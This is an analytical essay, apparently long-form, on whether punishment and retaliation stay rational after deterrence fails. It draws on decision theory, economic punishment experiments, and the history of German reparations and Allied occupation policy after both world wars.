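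But Gauthier allowed that a general policy of making and enforcing threats could be rational. Suppose a state faces fifty separate dangers with the same probabilities as before but on a much smaller scale, such as raids on border posts. Threatening retaliation each time reduces its expected total loss from 50 × 20 = 1,000 to 50 × 1.1 = 55. If one threat fails, carrying it out means a loss of 10, but the state is still far better off than it would expect to be without the policy. Carrying out an "apocalyptic" threat, however, would bring a disaster greater than everything the policy could ever gain. Gauthier concluded that no rational agent could sincerely make such a threat, and accepted that a rational agent might therefore have to go without its protection.

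The fifty small threats do not fully answer Vorobej, because the state would be even better off if it enforced the other threats and quietly skipped this one. Gauthier replies that skipping it would be incompatible with the policy the state sincerely adopted. That will not persuade someone who cares only about future consequences, unless others would notice the lapse. The dispute continues in work on updateless decision theory, which also judges whole policies rather than single acts.

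Gauthier's 1984 position supports burning the captured city if the threat was rational when the general made it. His 1994 position does so only if the general's policy of threatening cities has brought, or will bring, enough surrenders to outweigh its disadvantages. The 1994 position also gives the general a reason for restraint that Kavka's and Lewis's approach does not. Suppose another city surrenders in return for a promise of safety, which saves the army 50, and looting it would then bring in 5. An agent that considers only future consequences would loot the city if nobody would find out. For Gauthier, keeping the promise is rational because the army is still much better off than if it had never made one.

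### What a commander could know

Lewis thought it absurd to assume, as the example has so far, that the state knows retaliation to be useless. He compared the paradox to the Devil offering to save seven souls in exchange for one. He wrote that a Christian should not ask whether to accept, because the Devil has no power to sell salvation. Likewise, a commander has no way of knowing that vengeance is the only reason left to retaliate.

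After a large nuclear attack, a commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not which way the winds were blowing, how many people would survive, or whether the enemy had more missiles ready to fire. Surrender might be best, but a counterattack might destroy the unfired missiles, stop the war, or keep the enemy from dominating the aftermath. Lewis thought a counterattack could be the best available gamble, although it would kill enormous numbers of people who had no say in the original attack.

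Even a small chance of preventing a second strike can justify a counterattack. Suppose a counterattack would do 10 units of harm and has a 15% chance of preventing a second strike that would do another 100. It prevents 15 units of harm on average, so it is worth launching. At a 5% chance, it would prevent only 5 and would not be worth launching. Lewis thought a state should intend only the kind of counterattack that might do some good, and that this intention would provide "deterrence galore". He pointed out that the much smaller American arsenal of thirty-five years earlier had apparently been enough to deter Stalin.

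Kavka and Kenny doubted that this removed the paradox. They suggested that the useful counterattacks must still rest on an ultimate threat to answer an all-out attack with another, and that retaliating in that way would be pure vengeance. Lewis replied that no one under attack could tell whether the attack was all-out. He seems right about a president with minutes to decide, but a submarine can stay hidden for weeks, and its captain may have time to find out whether there is still a country to save.

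A victor usually has more time and better information than either of them. A general who occupies the enemy's capital and has collected its weapons can count them. He may still fear a future uprising, but then his reason for further harm is incapacitation, and he can ask whether guards or disarmament would prevent the uprising with less harm. Uncertainty could justify a nuclear counterattack, but it gives him much less of an excuse to keep punishing the enemy.

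### Machines, sealed orders and anger

A state that doubts its own will to retaliate can try to give up control of the decision. Kavka described three kinds of agent that might take over: people who strongly want to punish the offence, machines that retaliate automatically, and the state's own future self with altered values. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour argued that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some such arrangement guarantees that the state will carry out its threat.

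In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a nearly automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, later known as the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. The crew would have had no authority to reconsider the war. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet command systems, later argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was false.

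But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and a system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. An automatic system can also launch when no one has attacked. Suppose doubts about whether human officers would obey an order to retaliate raise the chance of attack from 1% to 2%, and the expected loss from 1.1 to 2.2. A well-publicised machine removes those doubts, but if it fires by mistake, its owner loses 10 from the launch and 100 from the enemy's response. The machine is worth having only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 1%.

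Each new British prime minister writes a letter of orders to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and a sealed copy goes into a safe on each boat. A commander would open it only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the government at home. The possible orders are said to include retaliating, holding fire, using his own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

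A letter ordering retaliation can bind the state very firmly, because the person who could have withdrawn it is probably dead. But the enemy never sees the letter, so an order to hold fire deters just as well. A prime minister can therefore keep threatening retaliation in public while privately forbidding it, since it would be useless by then. This is the bluff from the table, and it is safer than most because so few people could reveal it.

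People can also bind themselves through their emotions, a much older method. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, argued that anger and gratitude can make threats and promises believable when self-interest cannot. Because both are responses to what someone else does, they are more useful for this purpose than steady hatred or affection, which give the other person no particular reason to behave well.

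Robert Frank, also an economist, developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, Jones wants to steal Smith's $200 briefcase. Smith could get it back by suing, but he would lose $300 by missing a day of work. A purely self-interested Smith would not sue, and Jones, knowing this, would steal the briefcase. But if Jones expects Smith to be angry enough to sue whatever it costs, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Smith's temper has protected his property at no cost to him.

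This works only if others can recognise an angry temperament and it is hard to fake. Frank thought that faces, voices and past behaviour often reveal people's emotions well enough. The anger must also be hard to switch off, so if Jones steals the briefcase anyway, Smith goes to court, even though he ends up $100 worse off than if he had let the theft go.

Agents who have bound themselves to retaliate therefore sometimes punish when punishment can no longer achieve anything. Binding themselves may still have been wise, just as buying insurance can be sensible for someone whose house never burns down. So a pointless act of revenge does not show that the avenger's disposition was a bad one to have. Lewis doubted that people could keep the useful part of vengefulness and drop the rest. He thought vengefulness was inseparable from loyalty to one's own side, although he would not excuse vengeance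 that fell mostly on innocent people.

### Threats that surrender satisfies and threats it does not

A nuclear attack means that the threat meant to prevent it has failed, whereas surrender usually gives the victor what it demanded. If the besieged city opens its gates before the deadline, the general has no failed threat to carry out, and neither Gauthier's 1984 argument nor an automatic device gives him a reason to burn the city.

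Some threats, however, are meant to deter an enemy from starting a war rather than from continuing one. A state may warn its neighbour's leaders that it will execute them if they ever invade. If they do, surrendering will not undo the invasion. Once they are captured and disarmed, the victor is in the same position as a state whose nuclear threat has failed to prevent an attack. If there is no one else to deter and the captives pose no further danger, Kavka's and Lewis's reasoning favours sparing them, whereas Gauthier's original argument favours executing them.

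This kind of threat can also prolong the war it failed to prevent by giving the leaders a reason not to surrender. If the victor would lose another 50 to their resistance, it may do better to drop the threat and offer to spare their lives. But it may be unable to make this offer if it has handed the decision to a machine or made itself too angry to forgive.

Anger is especially hard to end when the enemy surrenders. A government can program a machine to stop at that point, but people who are angry about an invasion or a massacre may stay angry, because the surrender has not changed what happened. The same anger that made a threat believable can therefore make it harder to believe a promise of mercy that would have ended the war sooner.

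## Laboratory tests of punishment that cannot change behaviour

Anger keeps punishment going after a surrender only if people will give something up for revenge when it can achieve nothing else. This is hard to observe in ordinary life, because almost any punishment might teach the target or an onlooker something. Economists and psychologists have therefore set up games for real money in which punishment cannot teach anyone anything.

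### Punishment the target never learns of

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) describes a game for three strangers, run at the University of Zurich. Two of the players, the punisher and a bystander, start with 5 Swiss francs each and can entrust the money to the third, the trustee. The experimenters multiply it by a whole number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returns none, a quarter or half of it to one of the two, while a computer decides what the other gets. Finally, the punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by two francs for each franc spent.

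In open games, the trustee later received a letter showing how much the punisher had taken away. In hidden games, the trustee was told nothing about the deduction and could not infer it from the final payment, because the trustee did not know the multiplier or how much the computer had sent back. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden games before playing.

Someone who pays for hidden punishment cannot be trying to reform the trustee, but might dislike having less than someone else or enjoy making others poorer. To test for these motives, the experimenters included games in which the computer made both repayments, so that a trustee could end up just as rich without cheating anyone.

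The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. They earned 25 francs for taking part and played 54 games, each with different people. The experimenters then drew one game at random for each man and paid out its result.

The men punished trustees more often and more heavily for returning nothing than for returning a quarter or half, in both open and hidden games. The size of the repayment affected how much they spent on punishment, with a Cohen's d of 0.99 in open games and 0.74 in hidden ones. On this standard measure, 0.5 counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one. In hidden games, the men also spent more when the trustee had chosen the repayment than when the computer had (d = 0.63), so a dislike of inequality cannot explain all of the hidden punishment.

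The men spent even more when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues interpreted this extra spending as the value the men placed on telling the trustee that he had broken a norm, perhaps to deter him from doing it again. They conceded that some of it could also be retribution, since the news would hurt the trustee.

When the trustee had cheated the bystander instead, the men punished less, mainly because they wanted retribution less. Whether the trustee found out seemed to matter to them about as much as before.

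When asked afterwards about their motives, the men gave deterrence an average rating of 3.06 on a five-point scale and retribution 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence did spend more on open punishment than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But the men's ratings of retribution had almost no relation to how much they spent on it (0.02). A victor who denies wanting revenge may therefore still want it.

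### Punishment revealed only at the end

A punishment also loses most of its practical use if the target learns of it only after the game ends. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) tested this kind of punishment on 132 people from universities around Boston. They earned $23.33 on average, including $10 for turning up.

Participants played in groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 tokens, worth 3 cents each, and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. The players then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player. After each round, the computer formed new groups at random.

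After each round, 44 of the players learned how much they had lost to punishment. The other 88 learned only their total loss, after ten rounds. If people punish to make others contribute more in later rounds, the delay should have discouraged them. But players in the delayed games punished at least as much. In an average round, about 35% of them punished somebody, compared with about 24% in the ordinary games. They also punished selfishness more heavily. A player who contributed 10 tokens less than the rest of the group lost about 6.6 tokens to extra punishment in the delayed games and about 3 in the ordinary ones.

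The players in the delayed games all went on to play ten more rounds, so punishment in the first ten could in principle have influenced the later ones. But in the second ten, when punishment could no longer influence play, between 26% and 36% of the players in each session still punished somebody in an average round.

Contributions also held up, at about 12 tokens a round compared with about 8 in the ordinary games. Fudenberg and Pathak suggested that players expected selfish behaviour to be punished even though they could not yet see any punishment. An occupier's threat might work the same way on people who never see it carried out. The 4-token difference is less certain than the finding that punishment did not fall. Only two sessions used the ordinary rules, and one of them took place on the same day as a delayed session with similarly low contributions, so the difference may partly reflect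 who happened to attend.

The Zurich men punished less when the trustee would not find out, but the Boston players did not. One possible reason is that each man in Zurich played both kinds of game and could compare them, while each Boston player knew only one. The Boston players could also expect their targets to find out eventually.

### What winners take and losers burn

Neither experiment involved a fight, but Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) studied what people do after winning or losing one. Their paper, *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, first circulated as "After the war".

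Two players each start with an endowment, say 100 points. They decide at the same time how many points to spend on fighting, and the rest becomes their production. If both spend nothing, each keeps 100. Otherwise a lottery picks the winner, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spent on fighting. The three versions of the game differ in what happens next.

- In Total Conquest, the winner decides how much of the loser's production to take, and the loser can do nothing.
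- In Resistance, the winner announces a share, and the loser can then destroy some or all of the production before the winner collects.
- In Scorched Earth, the loser decides how much to destroy before knowing what share the winner will take.

A winner who wants only points will take everything. Each player's expected earnings are then

(own spending ÷ total spending) × (200 − total spending)

If both players spend 50 points on fighting, each can expect to finish with 50. If one of them changes that to 60 while the other stays at 50, the player who changed can expect 49.1, and cutting it to 40 gives 48.9, so neither gains by changing. The prediction is therefore that each side spends half its endowment on fighting, although both would have twice as much in peace. Peace is unstable because a player whose opponent spends nothing could spend one point, win for certain and finish with 199.

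The option to destroy hardly changes the prediction. A loser who will lose everything anyway gains no points by destroying it, and even a small chance that the winner will leave something is a reason not to.

In all, 206 people played these versions, each for twenty rounds. They faced changing opponents in ten rounds and the same opponent in the other ten. The table gives averages, with spending and earnings as percentages of the endowment.

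| Version | Opponents | Spent on fighting | Share winners took | Share losers destroyed | Earnings | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Conquest | Changing | 63.1% | 98.1% | – | 36.9% | 0.3% |
| Resistance | Changing | 45.6% | 64.5% | 24.9% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Scorched Earth | Changing | 57.3% | 92.9% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 0.6% |
| Total Conquest | Fixed | 38.1% | 81.1% | – | 61.9% | 26.3% |
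| Resistance | Fixed | 27.8% | 57.3% | 28.3% | 64.5% | 31.8% |
| Scorched Earth | Fixed | 37.1% | 78.1% | 40.7% | 54.2% | 27.5% |

With changing opponents, the winners in Total Conquest behaved almost exactly as predicted, and 88% of them took everything. But both sides spent too much on fighting. Average spending rose from 52% of the endowment in the first round to 72% in the tenth, mainly because players who had been on the weaker side sharply increased theirs, while those who had been stronger did not cut back. Fear of losing might explain the high spending, but not why losers destroyed their own production.

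Taking the loser's points is extraction rather than punishment, because it makes the winner richer and even a winner with no ill will would do it. Some winners may also have been retaliating, since in an earlier experiment that Lacomba and colleagues cite, people who could take a stranger's money without a fight took everything only 30% of the time. But winners may instead have felt they had earned the money. No version of the experiment let winners pay to hurt the loser with no gain to themselves, so the study does not show whether victors would do this.

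Losers could burn their own production to hurt the winner, though they gained nothing by it, and many did. In Resistance, they burned more when the winner claimed more. When claims were in the highest fifth, averaging 87.5%, losers burned 57% of their production. Of every 100 points burned, a loser facing an 87.5% claim gave up 12.5 and denied the winner 87.5. When the winner claimed everything, the loser gave up nothing by burning. In Scorched Earth, winners took even more, but losers burned only 35%. They seem to have been angrier about a claim already made than about one they could only expect.

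The threat of burning also restrained the winners in Resistance, and self-interest alone can explain this restraint. Given how the losers behaved, a winner would have earned the most by claiming 62%, close to the actual average of 64.5%. At 62%, the losers would have destroyed about a fifth, leaving the winner with about 50 of every 100 points, whereas the highest claims earned about 38. Because winning was worth less, both sides also spent less on fighting and earned more than in Total Conquest.

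Scorched Earth brought no such benefit, because the loser had to decide before the winner could promise moderation. The rules of Resistance solved this commitment problem by binding winners to the claim they announced, but a real conqueror can come back later and take the rest.

When players kept the same opponent, 37 of the 103 pairs had at least five rounds of peace, and most of those pairs had fought first. A fixed opponent should make no difference to people who want only points, because backward induction from the tenth round leads to a fight in every round. Peace after a fight is also hard to reconcile with the simplest models of reputation, in which one fight reveals a player as selfish and ends any hope of peace.

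In each pair that stopped fighting, one player had first spent nothing on weapons and almost certainly lost. In Total Conquest, peace followed in the next round 44% of the time if the winner then took little, and 6% of the time if the winner took a lot. These figures come from only 33 occasions in 20 pairs, but the difference is large. Burning the harvest did nothing to bring peace. In the last round some of the peaceful players attacked, as one would expect from the chain-store argument.

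### Whether the target has to know why

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether people will choose a milder punishment to make sure that the offender knows why he is being punished.

The experiment paired people online and paid each person $1.50 for a dull task, in which each pair had to adjust 50 sliders. One partner divided the work but had to keep either 10 sliders or 5. The other did not know the options were limited and saw only an unfair partner. The overworked partner then learned that both would receive a $1 bonus, and could cut the divider's bonus by 90 cents, by 50 cents or not at all, for free. The divider did not know about the bonus in advance.

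Only the 50-cent cut ever came with a message. The experimenters varied its content among 805 overworked partners, who chose as follows.

| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| The bonus is smaller than it could have been | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| The reason is unfairness | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The reason is unfairness, and the partner made the cut | 32% | 34% | 34% |

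Many people switched from the harshest punishment to the milder one when they could tell the partner the reason for it. Most of those who would have spared the partner still did. Participants did not think an explanation would make the partner suffer more, and the hope of improving the partner's future behaviour accounted for only about a sixth of the effect.

Molnar and colleagues concluded that people mainly want the target to understand, and that there is little evidence for pure retribution. They also criticised the Zurich experiment because people could have used its open punishment to make the trustee suffer, to make the trustee understand, or both.

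But the two teams use "retribution" differently. For Molnar and colleagues, it means wanting the target to feel bad, which a secret cut cannot achieve. If it means harm inflicted because of what the target did, their first row provides some evidence for it, since 63% of people cut the bonus of a partner who would never know. Molnar and colleagues attributed this to a wish for a fair distribution of money. There was no comparison group whose partners had behaved fairly, or whose work a computer had divided, so it is hard to tell which motive led people to cut the bonus.

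Punishers might also want to learn that their punishment has worked. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports a public-goods experiment in which some players knew they would later find out whether the others regretted their contributions and would change them in future. Knowing this did not lead to more punishment among the 203 people in the analysis, most of them recruited from a student pool in Cologne. Deterrence may still have mattered to them, because their targets learned of the punishment in either case. Someone who hoped to reform a selfish player therefore had the same reason to punish whether or not they would find out the result.

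If victors resemble the players in the slider experiment, a public verdict stating what the defeated did could replace some of the harm the victors would otherwise inflict. It would not reduce the harm inflicted by a victor who wants the defeated to be poor or dead.

### Revenge or equal payoffs

Someone who has lost money to a cheat is often poorer than the cheat, so they may want to punish the cheat either for revenge or to make their payoffs equal. After a war, the victor is usually better off than the people it has defeated, so a desire for equal payoffs gives it no reason to hurt them, but a desire for revenge does.

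Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to separate these motives with six short online games played by representative samples of 2,010 British and American adults. In one game, the player starts with 70 pence and another person with 50. If the other person steals 20, the player has 50 and the thief has 70. The player can then pay 10 to remove 30 from the thief, which leaves both with 40. In another game, the thief starts with only 30 pence, so the theft leaves both with 50, and punishing it would leave the player with 40 and the thief with 20. Somebody who wants equal payoffs would punish only in the first game, while somebody who wants revenge would punish in both.

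Across all the games, 43% of the participants never punished anyone. Another 13% punished exactly as they would if they wanted equal payoffs or to avoid having less than the thief. Only 15 people fitted the pattern for deterrence, 24 for enforcing a norm against theft, and 11 for revenge. About 41% fitted none of the patterns exactly. When Claessens and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for occasional mistakes, equality was still the most common motive among those who punished.

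Their definition of revenge is questionable, though. Participants counted as vengeful only if they punished even when a computer had decided on the theft. Those who punished every deliberate theft from themselves, and no other thefts, counted as seeking deterrence, although in the Zurich experiment punishing only deliberate cheats was the sign of retribution. The two groups combined still include only 26 people, about 1% of the sample. But to be counted in either group, participants had to make the right choice in all twelve decisions and pay for four or five punishments, while those who only wanted to avoid having less than the thief had to pay for just one.

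Claessens and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting conclusions about why people punish. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded in 2012 that people punish because they dislike inequality, not because they want revenge. In 2021 Deutchman and colleagues, including the same two researchers, concluded that revenge is a strong motive and inequality a weak one. In the Zurich experiment, the men punished deliberate cheating more than they punished a result that was just as unequal but produced by a computer, so dislike of inequality cannot fully explain their behaviour. Different games probably bring out different motives, and people may have several at once.

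### From small change to war

An agent that wants only money would never pay to punish anyone in the Zurich, Boston or British and American games. Many people did pay, and at least some of them valued the harm itself. They were not irrational in the sense used here, because satisfying a taste for retribution is a possible gain from punishment. But not everyone has this taste. In the delayed Boston games, between 15% and 50% of the players in each set of ten rounds never punished anyone, even though hurting a free-rider cost only 3 cents.

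Punishment cost very little in the other experiments too. For the Zurich men, each game had a one in 54 chance of counting, so a franc of punishment cost them about 2 centimes on average. In the British and American games, punishing someone cost less than 2 pence on average, and 38% of the participants doubted that their choices affected anybody's money. Such experiments can show that people have a taste for retribution, but not whether they would still punish if it cost them a substantial sum.

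In war, people must give up far more to punish an enemy than they do in the laboratory, but the injuries they want to avenge are also far greater, such as the death of a brother rather than the loss of 5 francs to a stranger. No laboratory can reproduce either increase, and we cannot tell from these experiments which is greater.

The samples also limit what the results can show about victors. The Zurich punishers were all young men, and the Boston and Cologne players came mostly from universities. Herrmann and colleagues, whom Fudenberg and Pathak cite, found that people in Boston, Melbourne and several Western European cities mostly punished those who contributed little, but this did not hold in other parts of the world. All these players also decided only for themselves, while a government decides for many people and others carry out its orders.

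A closer test would let the winner of a fight pay to destroy what the loser has left. The winner would gain nothing from this, and neither the loser nor anyone else would find out why it was gone. The test would also have to make some winners wait before deciding. Schelling thought victory had eased the Americans' fury by the time Japan lay defenceless, and people who punish a cheat minutes after losing their money may feel differently a year later.

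## Germany after 1918 and after 1945

The victors of the two world wars had years to decide whether to keep paying to make a defeated Germany poorer, a choice that no experiment offered. After 1918 they demanded enormous reparations, then collected less and less of them. After 1945 they began by dismantling German factories, but within three years the western victors were paying to restart German industry. The victors of 1945 also occupied the whole country, divided it and hanged some of its leaders, although people often remember the second peace as generous and the first as vindictive.

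### The bill of 1921

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) required Germany to pay for the damage to civilians, and one clause made Germany responsible for the losses that it and its allies had caused. Many Germans read this clause as a declaration of guilt. The historian Sally Marks notes in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978) that the clause does not mention guilt, and that Austria and Hungary signed treaties with the same clause but did not read it that way.

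The treaty left an Allied Reparation Commission to set the total. According to a French tally in Time magazine, the Allies wanted 375 billion gold marks in 1919, 269 billion in June 1920 and 226 billion in January 1921. In April 1921 the Commission settled on 132 billion, about $33 billion at the time. According to Marks, this was the lowest figure that the public in the continental countries due to receive the money would tolerate.

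The Reparation Commission's *Schedule of payments, May 5, 1921* (1921) split Germany's debt into three series of bonds. Germany had to pay 6% a year on 12 billion marks of A bonds and 38 billion of B bonds, or 3 billion a year. The other 82 billion were C bonds, which the Commission would issue only once Germany was paying enough to cover them too.

Each year, Germany was to pay 2 billion marks plus a quarter of the value of its exports towards the bonds. Exports of 4 billion marks a year would cover the A and B bonds. To cover all the C bonds too, Germany would have had to export nearly 24 billion marks' worth a year, more than twice what it exported in 1913.

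Marks argues that Allied experts knew Germany could never pay 132 billion gold marks and designed the C bonds to mislead their own voters. On her account, the real demand was 50 billion, less than Germany had recently offered. If so, more than half of the bill took nothing from Germany and mainly served to satisfy the Allied public. Some of those voters wanted revenge, but many wanted money to rebuild northern France or to repay American war loans. Germans also saw the headline figure, and it made them angrier about a debt they were never going to pay.

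### What Germany paid

Germany paid the first billion marks in full in the summer of 1921, while Allied troops held Düsseldorf and the customs posts in the west. The Allies then gave up the customs posts. In 1922 Germany paid about 435 million marks in cash and stopped cash payments that summer. The original schedule had called for just over 3 billion that year in cash and goods. Germany also owed coal, timber and dyes. Between January 1920 and January 1922 it delivered 37.6 million of the 53.2 million tons of coal due.

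Later settlements reduced the burden step by step.

| Year | Settlement | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Dawes Plan | 1 billion marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth |
| 1929 | Young Plan | 59 yearly payments, all below 2.5 billion, of which only 660 million a year was unconditional |
| 1931 | Hoover moratorium | No payments for one year |
| 1932 | Lausanne Convention | One last payment of 3 billion, which Germany never made because the creditors did not ratify the agreement |

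In all, Germany paid about 20.6 billion gold marks, or 16% of the headline figure. Nearly 8 billion of this dated from before May 1921, and most of that was credit for state property, such as the railways in territory Germany had lost.

### The occupation of the Ruhr

In January 1923 Germany missed its coal quota for the 34th time in 36 months. French, Belgian and Italian engineers went into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, to collect the coal themselves, accompanied by French and Belgian troops. Britain opposed the move but let French trains cross its zone of the Rhineland.

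The German government backed a campaign of passive resistance and paid for it with money it did not have, which destroyed a currency that was already falling steeply. The occupiers blockaded the district. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, reports that 300,000 starving children had to leave for farms in unoccupied Germany. That September a new German government gave up the resistance.

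Marks calculates that the Ruhr occupation brought in nearly 900 million gold marks after all expenses, including the cost of occupying the Rhineland. The British said it lost money because they compared the takings with the 1921 payment schedule, but by then that schedule was defunct and the alternative was to collect nothing.

The occupation was mainly coercion. The argument for stopping punishment applies only if the dispute is settled, and this one was not, because Germany had signed a peace treaty but still had to decide every few months whether to pay. Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, also wanted more than coal. Marks thinks he was trying to make Germany accept that it had lost the war. Germany's economy was inherently stronger than France's, and the gap would widen if France had to pay for its own reconstruction. France was therefore in the position of Fearon's declining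 state, with a recovering enemy on its border.

France won the contest in the Ruhr, but the occupation's profit of 900 million marks leaves out France's later losses. The franc fell, and France had few friends left and needed American loans. The Dawes Plan depended on a large loan to Germany, which the bankers at J. P. Morgan would not raise unless France accepted terms that made another such occupation virtually impossible. Lenders would not put money into a country that the French army might invade, and without their money Germany would not pay. France therefore gave up its threat so that payments could begin, which left it with little means of making Germany continue to pay.

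### The transfer problem

A government that owes reparations has to do two things. It has to collect marks from its taxpayers, and then it has to turn those marks into gold or foreign money, because a French builder has no use for German paper marks. Economists call the second step the transfer problem. Leaving out smaller items, such as earnings from shipping,

payment abroad = exports − imports + new foreign loans + gold and foreign assets sold

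In the long run, a debtor country can pay only by selling more abroad than it buys. Suppose Germany exports goods worth 10 billion marks a year, imports the same amount and owes 2 billion. It can raise exports to 12 billion, cut imports to 8 billion, or do some of each. It can also borrow the 2 billion or sell gold, but only for a time, because its gold will run out and it must repay loans with interest.

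The creditors did not want to buy those extra goods. British leaders feared that German exporters would take customers from British firms, which was one reason they pressed for lower reparations. The United States raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, while still expecting its allies to repay their war loans.

In 1929 the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that Germany might have to cut its wages and prices painfully far to sell enough abroad to pay reparations. Bertil Ohlin, a Swedish economist, replied that the payments would shift demand. Germans would have less to spend and would buy fewer imports, while the French would have more and would buy more of everything, so German prices might not have to fall much.

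Germany never really tested either theory, because foreigners lent it the money to pay reparations. A committee of bankers estimated in 1931 that Germany's foreign debts had grown by 18.2 billion marks more than its foreign assets between 1924 and 1930. Over the same years it paid 10.3 billion in reparations. Hitler later repudiated many of the loans, so much of the cost fell on foreign lenders.

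Marks therefore thinks that historians have greatly exaggerated the transfer problem. But the borrowing shows only that the problem did not matter while the loans lasted. Better evidence for her view comes from 1930 and 1931, when Germany's trade had improved enough to cover the reduced reparations. That trade could not also cover the interest on Germany's private debts, and President Hoover's moratorium put the private lenders first. The University of Wuppertal's *Reparation payments of the First World War* attributes the final cancellation to British and American investors' argument that huge claims would do more harm than good, even to the countries receiving the money.

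A victor that wants money from a defeated country needs that country to make and sell goods. This is awkward if the victor also wants to protect its own manufacturers or keep the country too weak to fight.

### Keynes and his critics

Keynes had attended the peace conference for the British Treasury and resigned in protest. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) he argued that Germany could pay at most about £2 billion, or 40 billion gold marks. He thought the rest of Europe could not recover without the German economy, and that deliberately impoverishing Central Europe would lead to revenge. His maximum was not far below the 50 billion gold marks of the A and B bonds, but in 1919 the Allies were discussing sums several times larger.

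Keynes (1921) devoted a chapter of *A Revision of the Treaty* to whether the Allies could legally charge Germany for war pensions. Marks replies that including the pensions only increased Britain's share and did not change the total, because the Commission had set it by estimating what Germany could pay.

Étienne Mantoux, a French economist who died fighting in 1945, wrote the best-known attack on Keynes, *The Carthaginian Peace*. He pointed out that German steel output had risen well above its pre-war level by the late 1920s, although Keynes had expected it to fall, and that Hitler's government spent several times as much on rearmament each year as the reparations Keynes had called unaffordable. This is a strong reply to the claim that Germany was too poor to raise the money, but a weaker one on the transfer problem, since Hitler spent most of that money inside Germany and did not have to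 turn it into dollars.

Marks thinks the debate over what Germany could pay misses the point, because German leaders were determined not to pay. They blamed reparations for the inflation, but it began during the war and accelerated sharply between the summer of 1921 and the end of 1922, when Germany was paying little. Prices were steadiest in the late 1920s, when Germany was paying the most. Government records from 1922 and 1923 show ministers putting off tax and currency reform in the hope of a smaller reparations bill.

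Keynes and Marks disagree about who was to blame, but both describe a creditor trying to extract money from a large, resentful country that could still resist. Marks thought it unwise to insult Germany without rigorously enforcing payment. But enforcement also cost money, and Britain and the United States had concluded fairly early that it was not worth it.

### Plans to make Germany poor

In 1944 the Allies expected a complete victory this time, and some of them wanted to make sure that Germany could never fight again. According to a wartime memorandum in the files of the US Department of State, military and economic controls could not reasonably guarantee this, because an industrial Germany could start another war within twenty to thirty years. The proposed solution was to deal with its heavy industry.

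The *Suggested Post-Surrender Program for Germany* (US Treasury Department, 1944) set out Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau's plan to disarm Germany completely, break it up, destroy its whole armaments industry and strip the Ruhr of all industry. Two weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill accepted much of this plan and looked forward to a mainly agricultural Germany (*Memorandum initialed by President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill*, 1944). They argued that German factories could switch easily from peace to war, and that the countries Germany had devastated were justly entitled to take its machinery.

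In a document reproduced by Teaching American History, Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that holding Germans at the edge of poverty would condemn them to servitude, since no amount of work could improve their lives, and that the resentment would far outweigh any advantage. According to an American assessment in the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1944, General, Volume I*, the British preferred to control German industry rather than destroy it because Britain would have to do most of the enforcing.

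Roosevelt backed away from the plan after newspapers got hold of it, but parts of it survived in JCS 1067, the orders that the American commander received in May 1945. The orders, set out in the US Department of State's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), barred him from taking steps towards Germany's economic recovery except where the occupation required them. He had to prevent starvation, as well as disease or unrest that would endanger his troops. Germans were not to live better than people in neighbouring Allied countries.

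The orders banned the production of aircraft, merchant ships, aluminium and synthetic oil, and limited steel, chemicals and machine tools to what the occupation needed. The commander was to close most research laboratories. Machinery from the banned industries would go to the Allies as reparations, and the commander was to destroy any left over that could make only banned goods. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to limit German industry to roughly half its pre-war level and steel production to 5.8 million tons a year.

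Most of this was incapacitation, and the main aim under the orders was to prevent another war. But the commander also had to make Germans understand that they could not escape responsibility for what they had brought on themselves. The limit on living standards is harder to explain as a way of preventing war, since a well-fed population without weapons is no more dangerous than a hungry one. Part of the official explanation was extraction, since lower German consumption would leave more for the occupying forces, freed prisoners and reparations.

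### Why the Americans changed course

The western victors soon found that they were paying for Germany's poverty. The British and American zones could not grow enough food for their people, who now included millions of refugees from the east. With little industry, the zones exported too little to pay for imported food. Former president Herbert Hoover, who inspected Germany for President Truman, reported in 1947 that British and American taxpayers were spending nearly $600 million a year to keep Germans in the two zones from starving. He thought a purely agricultural Germany could not support its population unless 25 million people died or left.

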